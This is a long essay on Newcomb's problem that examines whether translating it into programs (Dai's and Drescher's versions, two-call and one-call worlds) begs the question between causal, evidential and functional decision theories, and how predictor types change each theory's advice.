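Dai answered Drescher's puzzle with a program, and the discussion of that program is the fullest statement of the question-begging charge by someone who favoured one-boxing. With clearer names, and with `S` standing for the agent's code, Dai's program is:

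```
def world_pi(i):
    zero = (pi_digit(i) == 0)
    predicted = omega_predict(S, i, "full")
    if predicted != zero:
        one_box = S(i, "full")
        payout = 1001000 - 1000 * one_box
    else:
        one_box = S(i, "empty")
        payout = 1000 - 1000 * one_box
    return payout + 1000000000 * zero
```

`S` returns 1 to one-box and 0 to two-box, and `!=` means "differs from". The last line adds a billion if the digit is zero, to represent an agent that cares enormously about getting a zero. An agent that sees an empty box should clearly take both boxes, so the question is what `S` should do when it sees a full one.

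If it two-boxes, then one time in ten the digit is zero, the box is full and the return is 1,001,001,000. The other nine times the return is 1,000, so the average is 100,101,000. If it one-boxes, then one time in ten the digit is zero, the box is empty and the return is 1,000,001,000. The other nine times the return is 1,000,000, so the average is 100,900,100. One-boxing is better by 799,100. The billion doesn't affect this difference because it adds 100,000,000 to both averages.

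Drescher agreed with this answer and called the solution elegant, but he thought the important step came before the calculation, when Dai decided to use the same `S` in the prediction and in the choice. He said the physical causes in the story are uncontroversial and the program's structure should match them, but using one `S` in both places goes further by linking the prediction to the choice logically. He proposed an alternative in which the `omega_predict` line uses a constant, `S1`, which in fact gives the same output as `S`, so every actual run would come out the same. But if `S` returned something else, `S1` would stay as it is, the box would stay full, and two-boxing would gain $1,000, as a causal decision theorist says. Drescher wrote that UDT "may covertly beg the question", because someone has to choose between the two programs before applying the theory. He thought Dai had chosen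 the right one, and that "it remains to explain why".

Two people replied. (The page *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies* shows that the objections are Drescher's and that Dai wrote the reply about `S` being a constant. The other respondent refers to Dai in the third person, so was somebody else.)

Dai said that `S` is a constant, the code that implements UDT, and was never a variable that the reader could set to different values. An actual AI would care about all possible world programs and would learn which ones it is in by checking which of them call it with the inputs it has received, including everything Omega has told it. In these puzzles, he assumed that the agent had already received enough evidence from Omega to trust Omega's description.

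This explains how the agent would recognise its situation. It also moves the disputed link between choice and prediction out of the program. UDT also counts as the agent's code any function that always gives the same output, so an agent that could prove `S1` equivalent to `S` would treat Drescher's program the same way as Dai's. Whether you write `S` or `S1` matters only to someone who traces influence by names. The prediction varies with the choice because of UDT's rule for what counts as the agent's code, and a causal decision theorist can reject that rule while accepting every line of either program.

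The other respondent thought that the world program was part of the problem's description, not its analysis. The problem is as tricky in English as in code, and Dai had "just translated it faithfully". Drescher answered that several programs may be faithful to one description and still lead to different decisions. The respondent then proposed checking whether the candidate programs give the same output for every input. If they do, a good decision theory should treat them alike, and if they don't, the English description left something out. Some theories break a program into parts and represent the relations between them incorrectly, but a theory that considers only the program's inputs and outputs can't make that mistake.

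The test assumes that the right advice depends only on what a program returns, which causal decision theorists deny. The one-call and two-call programs return the same amount for every deterministic agent, so the test requires the same advice for both. But a causal decision theorist one-boxes in the first, where the act determines what is in the box, and two-boxes in the second, where it doesn't.

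Drescher gave a different answer. He said that his program and Dai's have the same causal structure and the same output for whatever `S` actually returns. They differ only in their counterfactuals, that is, in what the payout would be if `S` returned something else. He argued that working out such counterfactuals is a decision theory's main job. He thought the physical set-up fully specified the problem, and that a good theory would derive the counterfactuals from it. A program that already contains them includes what the theory is supposed to work out.

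Drescher's point applies directly to Nozick's story, which leaves open whether the prediction would have been different if you had chosen otherwise. Someone who turns the story into a program by writing `S` twice, and lets the reader replace both copies, assumes that the prediction would have been different.

### How much of the solving happens in the translation

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai called faithful translation a major open problem. He wanted to translate a person's preferences about the physical universe into preferences about how a program runs, so that an AI choosing by the second set would also satisfy the first. This is a different problem from turning a puzzle into code.

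He came closer to Drescher's worry in the comments under that post. A commenter had proposed a formal scheme in which the world program calls an "oracle", a sealed function guaranteed to return whatever you are going to choose. To decide, you substitute each of your options for the oracle's answer, simulate the world, and take the option with the best result. In Newcomb's problem, substituting "one" gives $1,000,000 and substituting "both" gives $1,000, so you one-box. The commenter thought the scheme was totally obvious in retrospect.

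Dai replied that if formalizing a problem takes real work, "you might be solving most of the problem yourself in there" and leaving little for the AI's decision algorithm to do. He asked how an AI that met Omega in real life would know to model it with this special kind of oracle. The commenter wasn't sure what an AI should assume when Omega gives it only a verbal description.

The instruction to put your option in place of the oracle's answer has the same effect as `change_function`, which changes both calls at once. Two-boxers can accept the guarantee that the oracle is always right and still reject the instruction, because the guarantee covers what actually happens, not what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The scheme is rigorous and recommends one-boxing, but that recommendation comes from a rule its designer chose.

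### Ranking agents and judging acts

Someone who wants to avoid counterfactuals might run the program with different agents and see which does best. Researchers often compare decision theories this way. Altair (2023) writes in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* that EDT and CDT, when formulated with Bayesian networks (graphs of probabilistic dependence), fail systematically on problems of this kind, while timeless decision theory consistently wins.

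To make the comparison explicit, you can turn the agent into a parameter:

```
def world_for(code):
    prediction = code()
    opaque_box = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = code()
    extra = 1000 if choice == "both" else 0
    return opaque_box + extra
```

The respondent in the Drescher exchange thought Dai should have written his program this way, so that the player controls `S`. Nobody disputes what `world_for` returns, but it still compares whole agents rather than two acts open to one agent.

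The argument from the ranking is known as "Why ain'cha rich?", which David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, used as the title of a 1981 paper. If two-boxing is so rational, one-boxers ask, why do the people who do it end up poor? The causalist answer is easiest to see with a predictor that makes mistakes. Take 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers, and a predictor that is right about 90% of each group:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
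|---|---|---|
| Found the opaque box full | 90 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Found it empty | 10 people, $0 each | 90 people, $1,000 each |
| Average | $900,000 | $101,000 |

One-boxers do much better on average. But among people who find a full box, two-boxers do better by $1,000, and the same is true among people who find an empty one. The causalist says that one-boxers are richer because most of them were offered more, and that each of them would have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

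In the two-call program, every one-boxer finds the opaque box full and every two-boxer finds it empty, so the causalist can't point to anybody who found the same amount and chose differently. The program is therefore more persuasive than a table of results that includes some wrong predictions. But it doesn't answer the causalist, because a claim about what you could have gained can be true even if nobody else has gained it.

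Drescher met the same difficulty when he defended his 90% and 10% figures for the pi puzzle. A commenter pointed out that *every* two-boxer who saw the million went home with it, and also had a digit equal to zero, so why not choose to be one of them once you have seen the million? Drescher replied that this fails if a counterfactual consequence of two-boxing is that the box would probably have been empty. So he had to say what would have happened otherwise before he could say which group to count. Counting everyone supports one-boxing, while counting only those who saw the same thing as you supports two-boxing, and the payoffs don't determine which count to use.

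The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the same disagreement in his discussion of FDT. He holds that two-boxing is rational when both boxes are transparent and you can see the million, because it guarantees you $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who one-boxes ends up with a million and most people who two-box leave with $1,000. On his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares think that how good a pattern of behaviour is for the agent determines whether it is rational. A causal decision theorist can agree that one-boxing is a good pattern and deny that this makes each act in it rational.

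### Whether the predictor rewards irrationality

Yudkowsky gives a sympathetic version of the two-boxer's reply. If someone offered you a million dollars to believe that the sky is green, you might want to acquire the belief, but the sky would still be blue. Likewise, the predictor offers you a large bribe to give up your rationality, and the size of the bribe doesn't make accepting it rational.

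Yudkowsky replies that Newcomb's predictor pays everyone it expects to one-box, however they reach the decision. This makes it fairer than a being that pays only people with a particular gene, or only people who list their options in English and pick the last one alphabetically, and refuses to pay anyone who makes the same choice for a different reason. He doesn't think decision theories should have to do well against beings like these. He calls a problem *decision-determined* if the payoffs depend only on the decisions an agent makes, and thinks a theory should do well on all such problems.

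The two-call program passes this test. `world()` uses only what `agent()` returns, so replacing the agent's code with different code that gives the same answer would not change the payoff. A program that read the agent's source code and left the box empty whenever it found a causal calculation would fail, and a causal decision theorist could rightly ignore it.

But "the decision" refers to two events here. The payoff depends on the output of the first call, which determines whether the box is filled, and on the output of the second, which determines what the agent takes. To say that it depends only on the agent's decision is to count both outputs as one decision. If you count only what the agent does after the box's contents are fixed, the payoff also depends on a prior state of the world, and Newcomb's problem looks less like a pure test of decisions. Yudkowsky's condition therefore shows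 that the predictor isn't biased against a way of thinking, but not that the prediction is part of your choice. So a two-boxer doesn't have to accept an argument from the ranking of agents to a conclusion about acts.

### Choosing the code before the prediction

A causal decision theorist who gets to pick the agent's code in advance will use `world_for` without objection. Installing code affects the prediction, as does the advance commitment that Yudkowsky described, so even under CDT, installing one-boxing code is worth $999,000 more than installing two-boxing code. An AI that followed CDT and expected to meet the predictor would rewrite itself to one-box if it could.

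The calculation changes once the prediction is over. Suppose the predictor ran the old code, and the agent can now install new code before the second call. The world then needs two parameters, one for the code the predictor ran and one for the code that acts. If the old code one-boxed, new one-boxing code gets $1,000,000 and new two-boxing code gets $1,001,000. If the old code two-boxed, new one-boxing code gets $0 and new two-boxing code gets $1,000. CDT now recommends the two-boxing code, just as it recommends the act of two-boxing. A LessWrong commenter said that such an agent will calculate with CDT's own expectations, so it won't see how rewriting itself could affect what is already in the box.

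An agent that CDT has rewritten is therefore not an FDT agent. It one-boxes against predictors that examine it after the rewriting, because the new code influences their predictions, and two-boxes against a predictor that examined it before. An FDT agent one-boxes in both cases if the earlier prediction came from the same decision function. Drescher raised a related case against disposition-based decision theory, a rival theory that evaluates an agent's dispositions. He argued that if Omega fills the box before the agent is born, the agent will two-box. A defender replied that the theory's author had already addressed this when he specified the relevant moment.

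One commenter thought CDT could endorse installing one-boxing code without being wrong about the act, because a theory that advises the programmer and a theory that advises the agent "are playing different games". Another objected that an agent can't settle at one time what it will do later and then do something else, since that would be against the laws of physics. Each seems right about their own case. If the installation worked, the later agent one-boxes, and CDT has nothing left to advise it about. If nobody installed the code, wishing that someone had doesn't put a million dollars in the box.

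One way to keep both judgments is to justify one-boxing by something other than decision theory. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the puzzles raise a separate consideration, something like cooperating with your past self, and claims that the recommendations stay the same. On this view, you would one-box because your past self would have wanted to commit you to it. A two-boxer could accept this and keep CDT as an account of what acts cause, but they would still need a reason to care about a commitment that nobody made.

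### Where the charge succeeds

The two-call program does not itself assume what causal decision theorists deny. It uses one function for both outputs, but it has no instruction to vary them together, and a causal decision theorist can run it, predict its output for every agent and still two-box. Someone does make the assumption if they replace both calls with "both", get 1,000, and present that as what *you* would have received by taking both boxes. The 1,000 is a result of `change_function`, and treating it as the value of your act assumes that the prediction would have changed with the act.

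Two-boxers should object to the one-call program on different grounds. CDT also recommends one-boxing there, so they should accept the program's answer but deny that the program describes Newcomb's problem.

There is nothing wrong with the `world_for` program or its ranking, which a causal decision theorist choosing code would use too. The mistake is inferring "this is the best thing to do now" from "this is the best code to have" without an argument. The charge that the program assumes what causal decision theorists deny is weakest against the version with separate copies, because there the one-boxer has to bring in an equivalence between functions from outside the program.

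A theory can't supply the missing argument just by defining dependence its own way. In one puzzle, the agent has enough computing power to simulate its predictor. A defender of UDT said that this predictor, like a rock, doesn't depend on the agent's decision. Drescher agreed that it doesn't in UDT's sense of "depend", but he questioned whether that sense is the right one for making decisions, and said UDT's use of it is "insufficient reason to agree". The defender replied, reasonably, that a dispute over UDT's answer doesn't disqualify the arguments for it.

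Causal decision theorists face the same demand. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, accuses John Pollock of begging the question against it in his treatment of Newcomb's problem. This is easy to do with the dominance argument. "Whatever is in the box, you get $1,000 more by taking both" is true, and every follower of EDT accepts it. But two-boxing follows only if you assign the same probability to the box being full whichever act you are considering, and EDT uses the probability given the act. A two-boxer who offers `change_act` as the neutral way to code the problem begs the question in the same way.

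## What makes two versions the same decision problem

A causal decision theorist can accept everything that `world()` returns and still object that `world()` isn't Newcomb's problem. Writers often restate the problem, usually without arguing that the new version is the same as the old one. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), for example, you always get the box that may hold the large sum, and you decide only whether to take a second box with a small sum. A footnote calls Nozick's wording "quite verbose" and presents the shorter text as the essence of the problem, as most authors perceive it.

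People disagree about what that essence is. Someone who says that two versions are the same decision problem could mean any of four things:

- The payoffs match, and so do the chances of finding a full box given each act (the payoff test).
- Your act has the same causal influence on the box's contents, or the same lack of influence (the causal test).
- The chooser knows the same things (the information test).
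- CDT and EDT conflict in the same way (the conflict test).

### Payoffs and probabilities

The payoffs in `world()` are Nozick's. The probabilities differ slightly, because Nozick's Being is almost certain to be right and the first call is never wrong. EDT and CDT each give the same advice at 100% accuracy as at 99%, but the philosopher Terence Horgan gave an argument for one-boxing that depends on certainty, which the blogger thiagovscoelho quotes in *Against Newcomb* (2025). Horgan argues that if you know your act will match the prediction, and you know this without relying on any belief about which act you will choose, then you lack the power to end up with $1,001,000 or with $0. The best result within your power is the million. Horgan also gives a parallel argument for two-boxing. Either you have the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, or you have the power to get $1,000 or $0, and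 taking both boxes is better either way.

David Lewis thought the predictor need not be very accurate. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), he averages your probability that the predictor is right if you take the thousand and your probability that it is right if you leave it. CDT and EDT disagree whenever this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With the usual payoffs, the threshold is 0.5005. Only the average matters, so the predictor could be right about 99% of two-boxers and only 2% of one-boxers, for an average of 50.5%. EDT would then value one-boxing at $20,000 and two-boxing at $11,000.

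Two versions with the same overall success rate can still be different decision problems. Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that the problem has no determinate solution if "highly accurate" means only that the predictor is usually right across all participants. Suppose 95 of every 100 people two-box. A predictor that always expects two-boxing is right about 95 of them, but it never fills the box, so EDT recommends taking the $1,000. Another predictor might also be right about 95, made up of all five one-boxers and 90 of the two-boxers. EDT would then value one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at about $53,600. Neal replies that it is natural to require the predictor to predict both one-boxers and two-boxers well. The program is highly accurate in both senses, because the first call is right about every deterministic agent.

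If `agent()` can use random numbers, the program matches Nozick's story less closely. Suppose it returns "one" with probability p, independently on each call. The first call then fills the box with probability p, and the average total is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is $500,500 at p = 0.5. Nozick's Being leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomize, so the same agent would average $500 against the Being. The program instead follows a rule that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested in 2013, in which a predictor that expects you to one-box with probability p fills the box with probability p. Under this rule, EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, so they still disagree. Neal considers Nozick's rule unmotivated, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

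You also have to decide whose probabilities should match. In Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes a single prediction for everybody. It fills the box for everyone if most people would one-box, and for no one if most would two-box. You know only that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and you consider these equally likely. If you see yourself as typical, choosing one box raises the probability that the proportion is 80%, and so that the box is full, to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Likewise, choosing both boxes makes it 80% probable that the box is empty. These are the same probabilities you would have with a predictor that is 80% accurate. But an outside observer would see a predictor that is right about everyone who makes the majority choice and wrong about everyone else. Two-boxers also always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so "Why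 ain'cha rich?" has no force against them.

### What the act can affect

Nozick said in his 1969 essay that he would not consider influence backwards in time. Neal similarly requires that the predictor be part of the physical world and unable to see the future directly. Without such an exclusion, the puzzle would disappear. Leslie (1991) describes a chooser who knows that two-boxing causes the earlier prediction of two-boxing. Two-boxing would therefore cause the box to be empty beforehand, and a follower of CDT would one-box to make the million appear. (Leslie thinks backwards causation is so strange that we had best abandon the idea.) This version could have the same payoffs and probabilities as Nozick's, so it could count as the same problem under the payoff test but not under the causal one.

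Lewis cared about the order of events only as a way to rule out your choice affecting whether the million is in the box. Putting the million in place before you choose is one good way to do that, but the prediction could also happen during or after your choice, as long as your choice has no effect on it. In the program, if you move the lines about `choice` and `extra` above the lines about `prediction` and `opaque_box`, the total stays the same, because neither call uses the other's result.

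Wolpert and Benford also hold that the order is irrelevant, and they say that their analysis applies even when the "prediction" algorithm directly observes what you choose. Lewis's condition excludes this case because your act would determine what is in the box. The one-call program works this way, so it would count as a version of the problem for Wolpert and Benford but not for Lewis.

The two-call program passes the causal test by Lewis's standard, because the second call's value is used only to compute `extra` and can't affect what is in the box. Followers of FDT include the decision function's output in their causal graph, but they do the same for the story about Omega, so this gives them no reason to treat the program as a different problem.

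Neal is stricter about timing than Lewis. He requires the predictor to fill the boxes before the chooser starts deliberating, because earlier deliberation might influence the prediction, and he wants the chooser to have ample time afterwards. He criticizes a proposal by J. H. Schmidt that allows only one minute to decide. Neal says that if Schmidt's argument needs that limit, his paper refutes itself, because it took more than a minute to write. In the program, an agent that deliberates for an hour does so twice, once when the predictor runs its code and again after the box is filled. The agent therefore has plenty of time after the box is filled, but its second deliberation must reach the same decision as the first.

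That seems to conflict with another of Neal's conditions, that choosers are free to reconsider and may reach a new conclusion. He means "free" in the ordinary sense, which doesn't require indeterminism. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argues that you have effectively decided before the prediction even if you have never considered the question, because thinking about it only reveals a view you already held. Neal answers that people sometimes reconsider a view and abandon it. Both descriptions partly fit `agent()`. Its code can lean towards one box and switch halfway through, but it will do so in both calls.

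The philosopher James Joyce included a similar condition about freedom in his 2018 list of five conditions that distinguish genuine Newcomb problems from what he called pseudo-Newcomb problems. Two of the others concern the predictor's examination of the chooser's brain state, and the remaining two concern how the predictor fills the boxes and how accurate it is. Neal objects that the predictor needn't examine brains, and that examining them wouldn't be enough for a highly reliable prediction. Read literally, Joyce's list excludes an agent without a brain. If you treat the code as the brain state, the predictor examines it as thoroughly as anyone could by running it in the first call.

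### What the chooser knows

Nozick's chooser knows the rules and the Being's record, but not the prediction. Neal adds that participants must believe they know the whole setup, on evidence so strong that they ignore the possibility of a mistake. He also requires that nothing else they know change how reliable they expect the prediction to be. He shows that this second requirement can fail even when the predictor has the stated accuracy across all participants. Suppose half the participants decide to one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart. It predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, so it is right about 80% of those who one-box and 80% of those who two-box. But if you have settled on 0.8, you know the predictor predicted that you would one-box. The million is there whichever act your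 random number selects, so even EDT gives you no reason to leave the $1,000.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez asks for something similar. In a passage that thiagovscoelho quotes, he says that the person choosing must be able to work out what both CDT and EDT recommend, and so must know their own probabilities and preferences. It isn't enough for an observer to see the conflict, because Newcomb's problem is supposed to be a dilemma for the person choosing.

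The text of `world()` doesn't settle whether the program passes this test. The function `agent()` takes no input, so everything the agent knows has to be in its code already. If the code is just an instruction to return "one", the agent knows nothing about boxes, and Bermúdez wouldn't call its situation a dilemma. Slepnev's agent, which has the source code of both the world and itself, knows much more than Nozick's chooser does. You could write an agent somewhere in between, that knows the rules and the predictor's record but can't read its own code. (If it also can't tell whether it is the first call or the second, it doesn't know everything about the setup, as Neal's condition demands.)

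thiagovscoelho thinks that nobody could have the knowledge that the problem requires. Following Horgan, he takes the essential feature to be that you know your act will match the prediction before you have any evidence about which act you will choose. He argues that you could know this only in two ways. You might know both the prediction and the act, which requires evidence about the act, or you might know of some mechanism that links what determines the one to what determines the other. If the mechanism bypasses your deliberation, you have no decision to make. If your deliberation still makes a difference, he says, you can no longer be sure of the match.

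The two-call program looks like a counterexample to that last step. You can see from the code that the calls must agree, even if you don't know what either returns. The deliberation takes place inside `agent()` on both calls, so it isn't bypassed, and any difference it makes to the act it also makes to the prediction. The code therefore gives Horgan's kind of knowledge a clearer basis than Nozick's story does, at least for an agent that can read `world()` and trusts it.

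Maitzen and Wilson raise another objection to the story itself. They argue that you face a Newcomb choice only if you believe that the contents of the box depend on a prediction of what you will do in these very circumstances, and that describing the circumstances leads to a vicious regress because they include that belief. Programs can refer to themselves in this way without trouble. The text of `world()` mentions `agent()`, the text of `agent()` can include a copy of `world()`, and both texts are finite. The circular description alone therefore doesn't make the problem unintelligible, though whether a person's beliefs can refer to themselves as harmlessly as code can is a separate question.

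### Where CDT and EDT disagree

Bermúdez makes the conflict between the theories part of his definition. Write the possible payoffs of one-boxing as a1 when the box is full and a2 when it is empty, and those of two-boxing as b1 and b2. His conditions are:

1. b1 > a1 and b2 > a2, so two-boxing dominates.
2. a1 > b2, so a million alone is better than a thousand alone.
3. The state of the box is causally independent of both acts.
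4. A full box is probabilistically dependent on one-boxing, and an empty box on two-boxing.
5. EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing.

Lewis was more relaxed about the fifth condition. He thought the conflict made the problem interesting, but he wrote in a footnote that a case with too poor a predictor to produce any conflict "might legitimately be called a version of Newcomb's Problem". Arbital's wiki entry *Newcomblike decision problems* uses a different loose definition, which covers any scenario where your choice correlates with the outcome by some route other than the physical consequences of your act. It lists predictors, people similar to you and people with different genes as examples.

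The conflict test alone admits too many cases. Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case passes it, as long as you can't already tell whether you have the gene. But FDT gives the same answer as CDT about the gum and the same answer as EDT about Newcomb's problem, so a follower of FDT has good reason to say that the two cases differ in an important way.

The two-call program produces the conflict only if the agent takes itself to be the second call and is unsure what it will return. Here is how the program and three other versions compare with Nozick's story:

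| Version | Payoff test | Causal test | Information test | Conflict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two calls | Passes, except that the prediction is certain | Passes | Depends on what you write into `agent()` | Passes if the agent thinks it is the second call and is unsure of its answer |
| One call | Passes, except that the prediction is certain | Fails | Depends on what you write into `agent()` | Fails |
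| Known backwards causation | Passes | Fails | Fails, because the chooser knows of the influence | Fails |
| Impersonal prediction | Passes for the chooser, fails for an outside observer | Passes | Passes if the chooser feels typical | Passes |

The answer for the two-call program depends on the information test, which you can't apply without specifying more about the agent.

### Whether Nozick's story is a single problem

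Some philosophers deny that the original problem is the fixed standard that all of this takes it to be. According to Neal, Mackie (1977) concluded in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* that no conceivable situation satisfies everything that readers would naturally take the story to specify. Mackie also thought it pointless to ask what to do if your previous character already determines your choice, though he softened this for cases where the determination isn't rigid.

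You can run the program, so on Mackie's view it must leave out part of the intended story. The missing part seems to be an open choice, since a deterministic agent's code fixes what it does, as he thought a fixed character would. But the same worry applies to any predictor that is almost always right, because it must rely on something that nearly fixes the choice. Joyce argues that freedom of choice is compatible with that.

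Wolpert and Benford claim that the story fits two different games. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. Fearful thinks the predictor controls P(g | y), the probability of each prediction g given your choice y, and you control P(y), the probability of each choice. Realist thinks the predictor controls P(g), the probability of each prediction, and you can set the probabilities of your choices however you like, but they are the same for either prediction.

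Wolpert and Benford prove that, in general, the predictor can't have a fixed accuracy for each act while your choice is independent of the prediction, as Realist assumes. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about each act and you one-box half the time. In 100 runs, it will predict one-boxing in 50, and you will one-box in 45 of these. It will predict two-boxing in the other 50, and you will one-box in only 5. Your choices are therefore correlated with the predictions, which contradicts Realist's assumption. With this predictor, the assumption holds only if you always make the same choice. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the question "is not properly posed", and that it has a unique answer once you say which game you are playing.

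A deterministic agent is that exception. If `agent()` returns "one" every time, it does so with the same probability whatever the prediction, so both descriptions are true of it. The descriptions differ only when you consider several possible agents, or imagine this one returning something else. You then have to choose how to edit the code, and `change_function` gives Fearful's game while `change_act` gives Realist's. Translating the story into code therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity that Wolpert and Benford see. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), a game theory paper, attributes the same difference to counterfactuals.

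Neal replies that a two-boxer doesn't need Realist's assumption. In the 100 runs above, the box is full half the time, so CDT values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000, even though choice and prediction are plainly correlated.

Neal seems to be right about CDT. Wolpert and Benford could still say that the story doesn't specify what to hold fixed when you imagine choosing differently, but that is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about. If each answer defined a separate problem, each side would be right about its own problem, and their dispute since 1969 would not have been a real disagreement.

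### Lewis's replica and Neal's human chooser

Lewis reduces Newcomb's problem to three conditions. First, you can take a thousand or leave it. Second, you may also get a million, but nothing you do now affects whether you get it. Third, you get the million only if a "potentially predictive process" has an outcome that would justify predicting that you will leave the thousand. Nobody has to make a prediction, since a computer could send a pulse of current to a machine that puts the money in the box.

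David Lewis's best example of a predictive process is simulation, which means making a replica of you, putting it in a replica of your situation, and seeing whether it takes its thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a small working model, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. Slepnev's two-call program, written three decades later, is very close to this. The first call is the replica, the second is you, and the line that sets `opaque_box` corresponds to the money machine.

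Lewis still took the thousand when the prediction came from a replica of the chooser. He relied on the usual dominance argument, however reliable the process and however certain the chooser was that the replica would decide the same way. *Can you control the past?* draws nearly the opposite conclusion about an exact copy of you in a distant room. It argues that you in effect control what the copy does, because you can make words appear on its whiteboard by writing them on your own. Both writers accept that the copy will match you, so describing a predictor as a copy doesn't commit anyone to one-boxing.

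(Lewis went on to identify the replica with another prisoner in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Bermúdez rejects this step, because he thinks that the other prisoner's choice must be independent of yours. His objection doesn't affect a replica that exists only to predict you.)

The program fails the first of Neal's thirteen conditions, which requires human participants. He also wants them to come from a population in which some people one-box and others two-box, so that the predictor's accuracy can be a frequency, but `world()` contains a single agent that makes the same choice every time. The program's prediction is also never wrong, and Neal doesn't see how a participant could be certain of facing a perfect predictor. You could fix some of this by drawing many different agents and adding a line that occasionally flips the prediction.

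Lewis would probably call the human chooser one of the "inessential trappings", since he was willing to replace the human predictor with a machine and the replica with an abacus. But Neal restricts the problem to human choosers because he thinks the debate has lasted so long due to people not considering concrete situations that could happen. He wants to judge what real people should do when the predictor works by ordinary means, such as statistics about people like them. He treats an accurate simulation of a chooser's thoughts separately, as a fantastic case that may break the conditions of the problem.

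This difference affects how each of them can answer a one-boxer who raises the program case. Lewis considers it a proper Newcomb problem, so he has to defend two-boxing in it, and he does. Neal can grant that one-boxing is right when the predictor runs your mind and still recommend both boxes to Nozick's chooser, provided the Being doesn't work that way.

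## Prediction with and without running the agent's code

Nozick's chooser knows the Being's record but not its method, and very different methods can produce the same record. Suppose that 50 people one-box, 50 two-box, and the predictor is right about 40 in each group. It could have run a perfect copy of each person but left the boxes to an assistant who filled one in five wrongly in each group. It could also have tested everyone for a gene carried by 40 of the one-boxers and 10 of the two-boxers, and predicted one-boxing only for the people who had it.

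EDT gives the same advice whether or not the predictor runs the agent's code. If you think the predictor's record applies to you, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. To apply CDT or FDT, you also need to know something about what produced the record. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) appeals to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that when two things correlate and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. Nozick's story doesn't specify the common cause, but anyone who writes the problem as a program has to choose one.

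### Five predictors and their causes

In `world()`, the text of `agent()` determines what both calls return, so it is their common cause. The second call has no effect on what is in the box, so CDT recommends taking both boxes if you are sure that you are the second call. EDT and FDT recommend taking only one.

Another predictor could read the text of `agent()` without running it and look for a proof of what it returns. The text is again the common cause, this time of the proof and the act, and all three theories give the same advice as for the literal run. FDT doesn't require anyone to have run the code, because what someone can prove about a function's output depends on what the output is.

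Running and proving come apart when an agent uses the predictor's method on itself:

```
def agent():
    return "both" if predictor() == "one" else "one"
```

An agent can call `predictor()` and do the opposite of what it predicts. If `predictor()` works by running `agent()`, the two functions call each other forever and the agent never chooses. If `predictor()` always returns an answer, that answer is wrong. cousin_it raised this objection to an Omega that scans your brain without simulating you, since you could build the same scanner, find out what it predicts, and then do as you please. One commenter replied that a scanner that works 99.9999999% of the time would pose the same problem, and another that Omega could refuse to play with anyone whose plans lead to a contradiction. Yudkowsky said in the thread that he had the scanner in mind. Rice's theorem implies that no single method can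 predict what every possible program will do. Yudkowsky thought this was no obstacle to predicting humans, who seem strongly attached to their opinions about Newcomb's problem.

A category predictor relies on statistics about people like you, so its program has only one call to `agent()`:

```
def world_category():
    prediction = usual_choice[category]
    opaque_box = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
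    choice = agent()
    extra = 1000 if choice == "both" else 0
    return opaque_box + extra
```

Here `category` is the group you belong to, and `usual_choice` is a table of what most people in each group did in the past. The common cause is whatever in your background both put you in the group and shaped how you think. The label may have no influence on your choice. Neal's example is being less than 180 cm tall, which probably has little effect on how anyone decides but makes it more likely that the person is female. CDT recommends taking both boxes, and EDT recommends taking one as long as you don't know too much about your category. FDT seems to recommend taking both, since the line that sets the prediction never uses your decision function. But whether it does depends on whose choices went into the table.

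If the predictor reads a trait you were born with, such as a gene, that trait is a common cause of the prediction and, through your inclinations, of your act. This is Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case with money in place of abscesses, so CDT and FDT recommend taking both boxes. EDT recommends taking one unless you can tell which version of the gene you have.

Someone might also stipulate that an oracle is always right. This excludes any run in which the prediction and the act differ, but it leaves open why they always match, and several arrangements would satisfy it. cousin_it suggests a time loop, in which Omega reads your decision from the future. Your act then causes the prediction, and every theory recommends one box. Paul Crowley, a commenter, suggests a conjuring trick that puts the million in the box after you choose, which leads to the same recommendation. In the same thread, Toby Ord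 describes an Omega that fills the box at random and destroys the world if your choice doesn't match. Everyone still alive would remember a perfect record, even though Omega had no predictive skill. Ord thinks the right choice would then depend on the odds Omega used. cousin_it also lists a godlike Omega that nobody can copy, and concludes that nobody could model it mathematically either.

| Predictor | What links the prediction to the act | CDT | EDT | FDT |
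|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent's code | The code | Two-box, if sure of being the second call | One-box | One-box |
| Proves what the code returns | The code | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| Uses statistics on categories | Shared background | Two-box | One-box, if ignorant of the category | Apparently two-box |
| Reads a trait present from birth | The trait | Two-box | One-box, if ignorant of the trait | Two-box |
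| Is right by stipulation | Not stated | Two-box, if the act can't affect the box | One-box | Not settled |
| Uses a time loop | The act causes the prediction | One-box | One-box | One-box |

### A predictor that needs only statistics

Neal thinks a category predictor could exist today. It would need records of how often people in each category take one box, and a rule for turning these rates into predictions.

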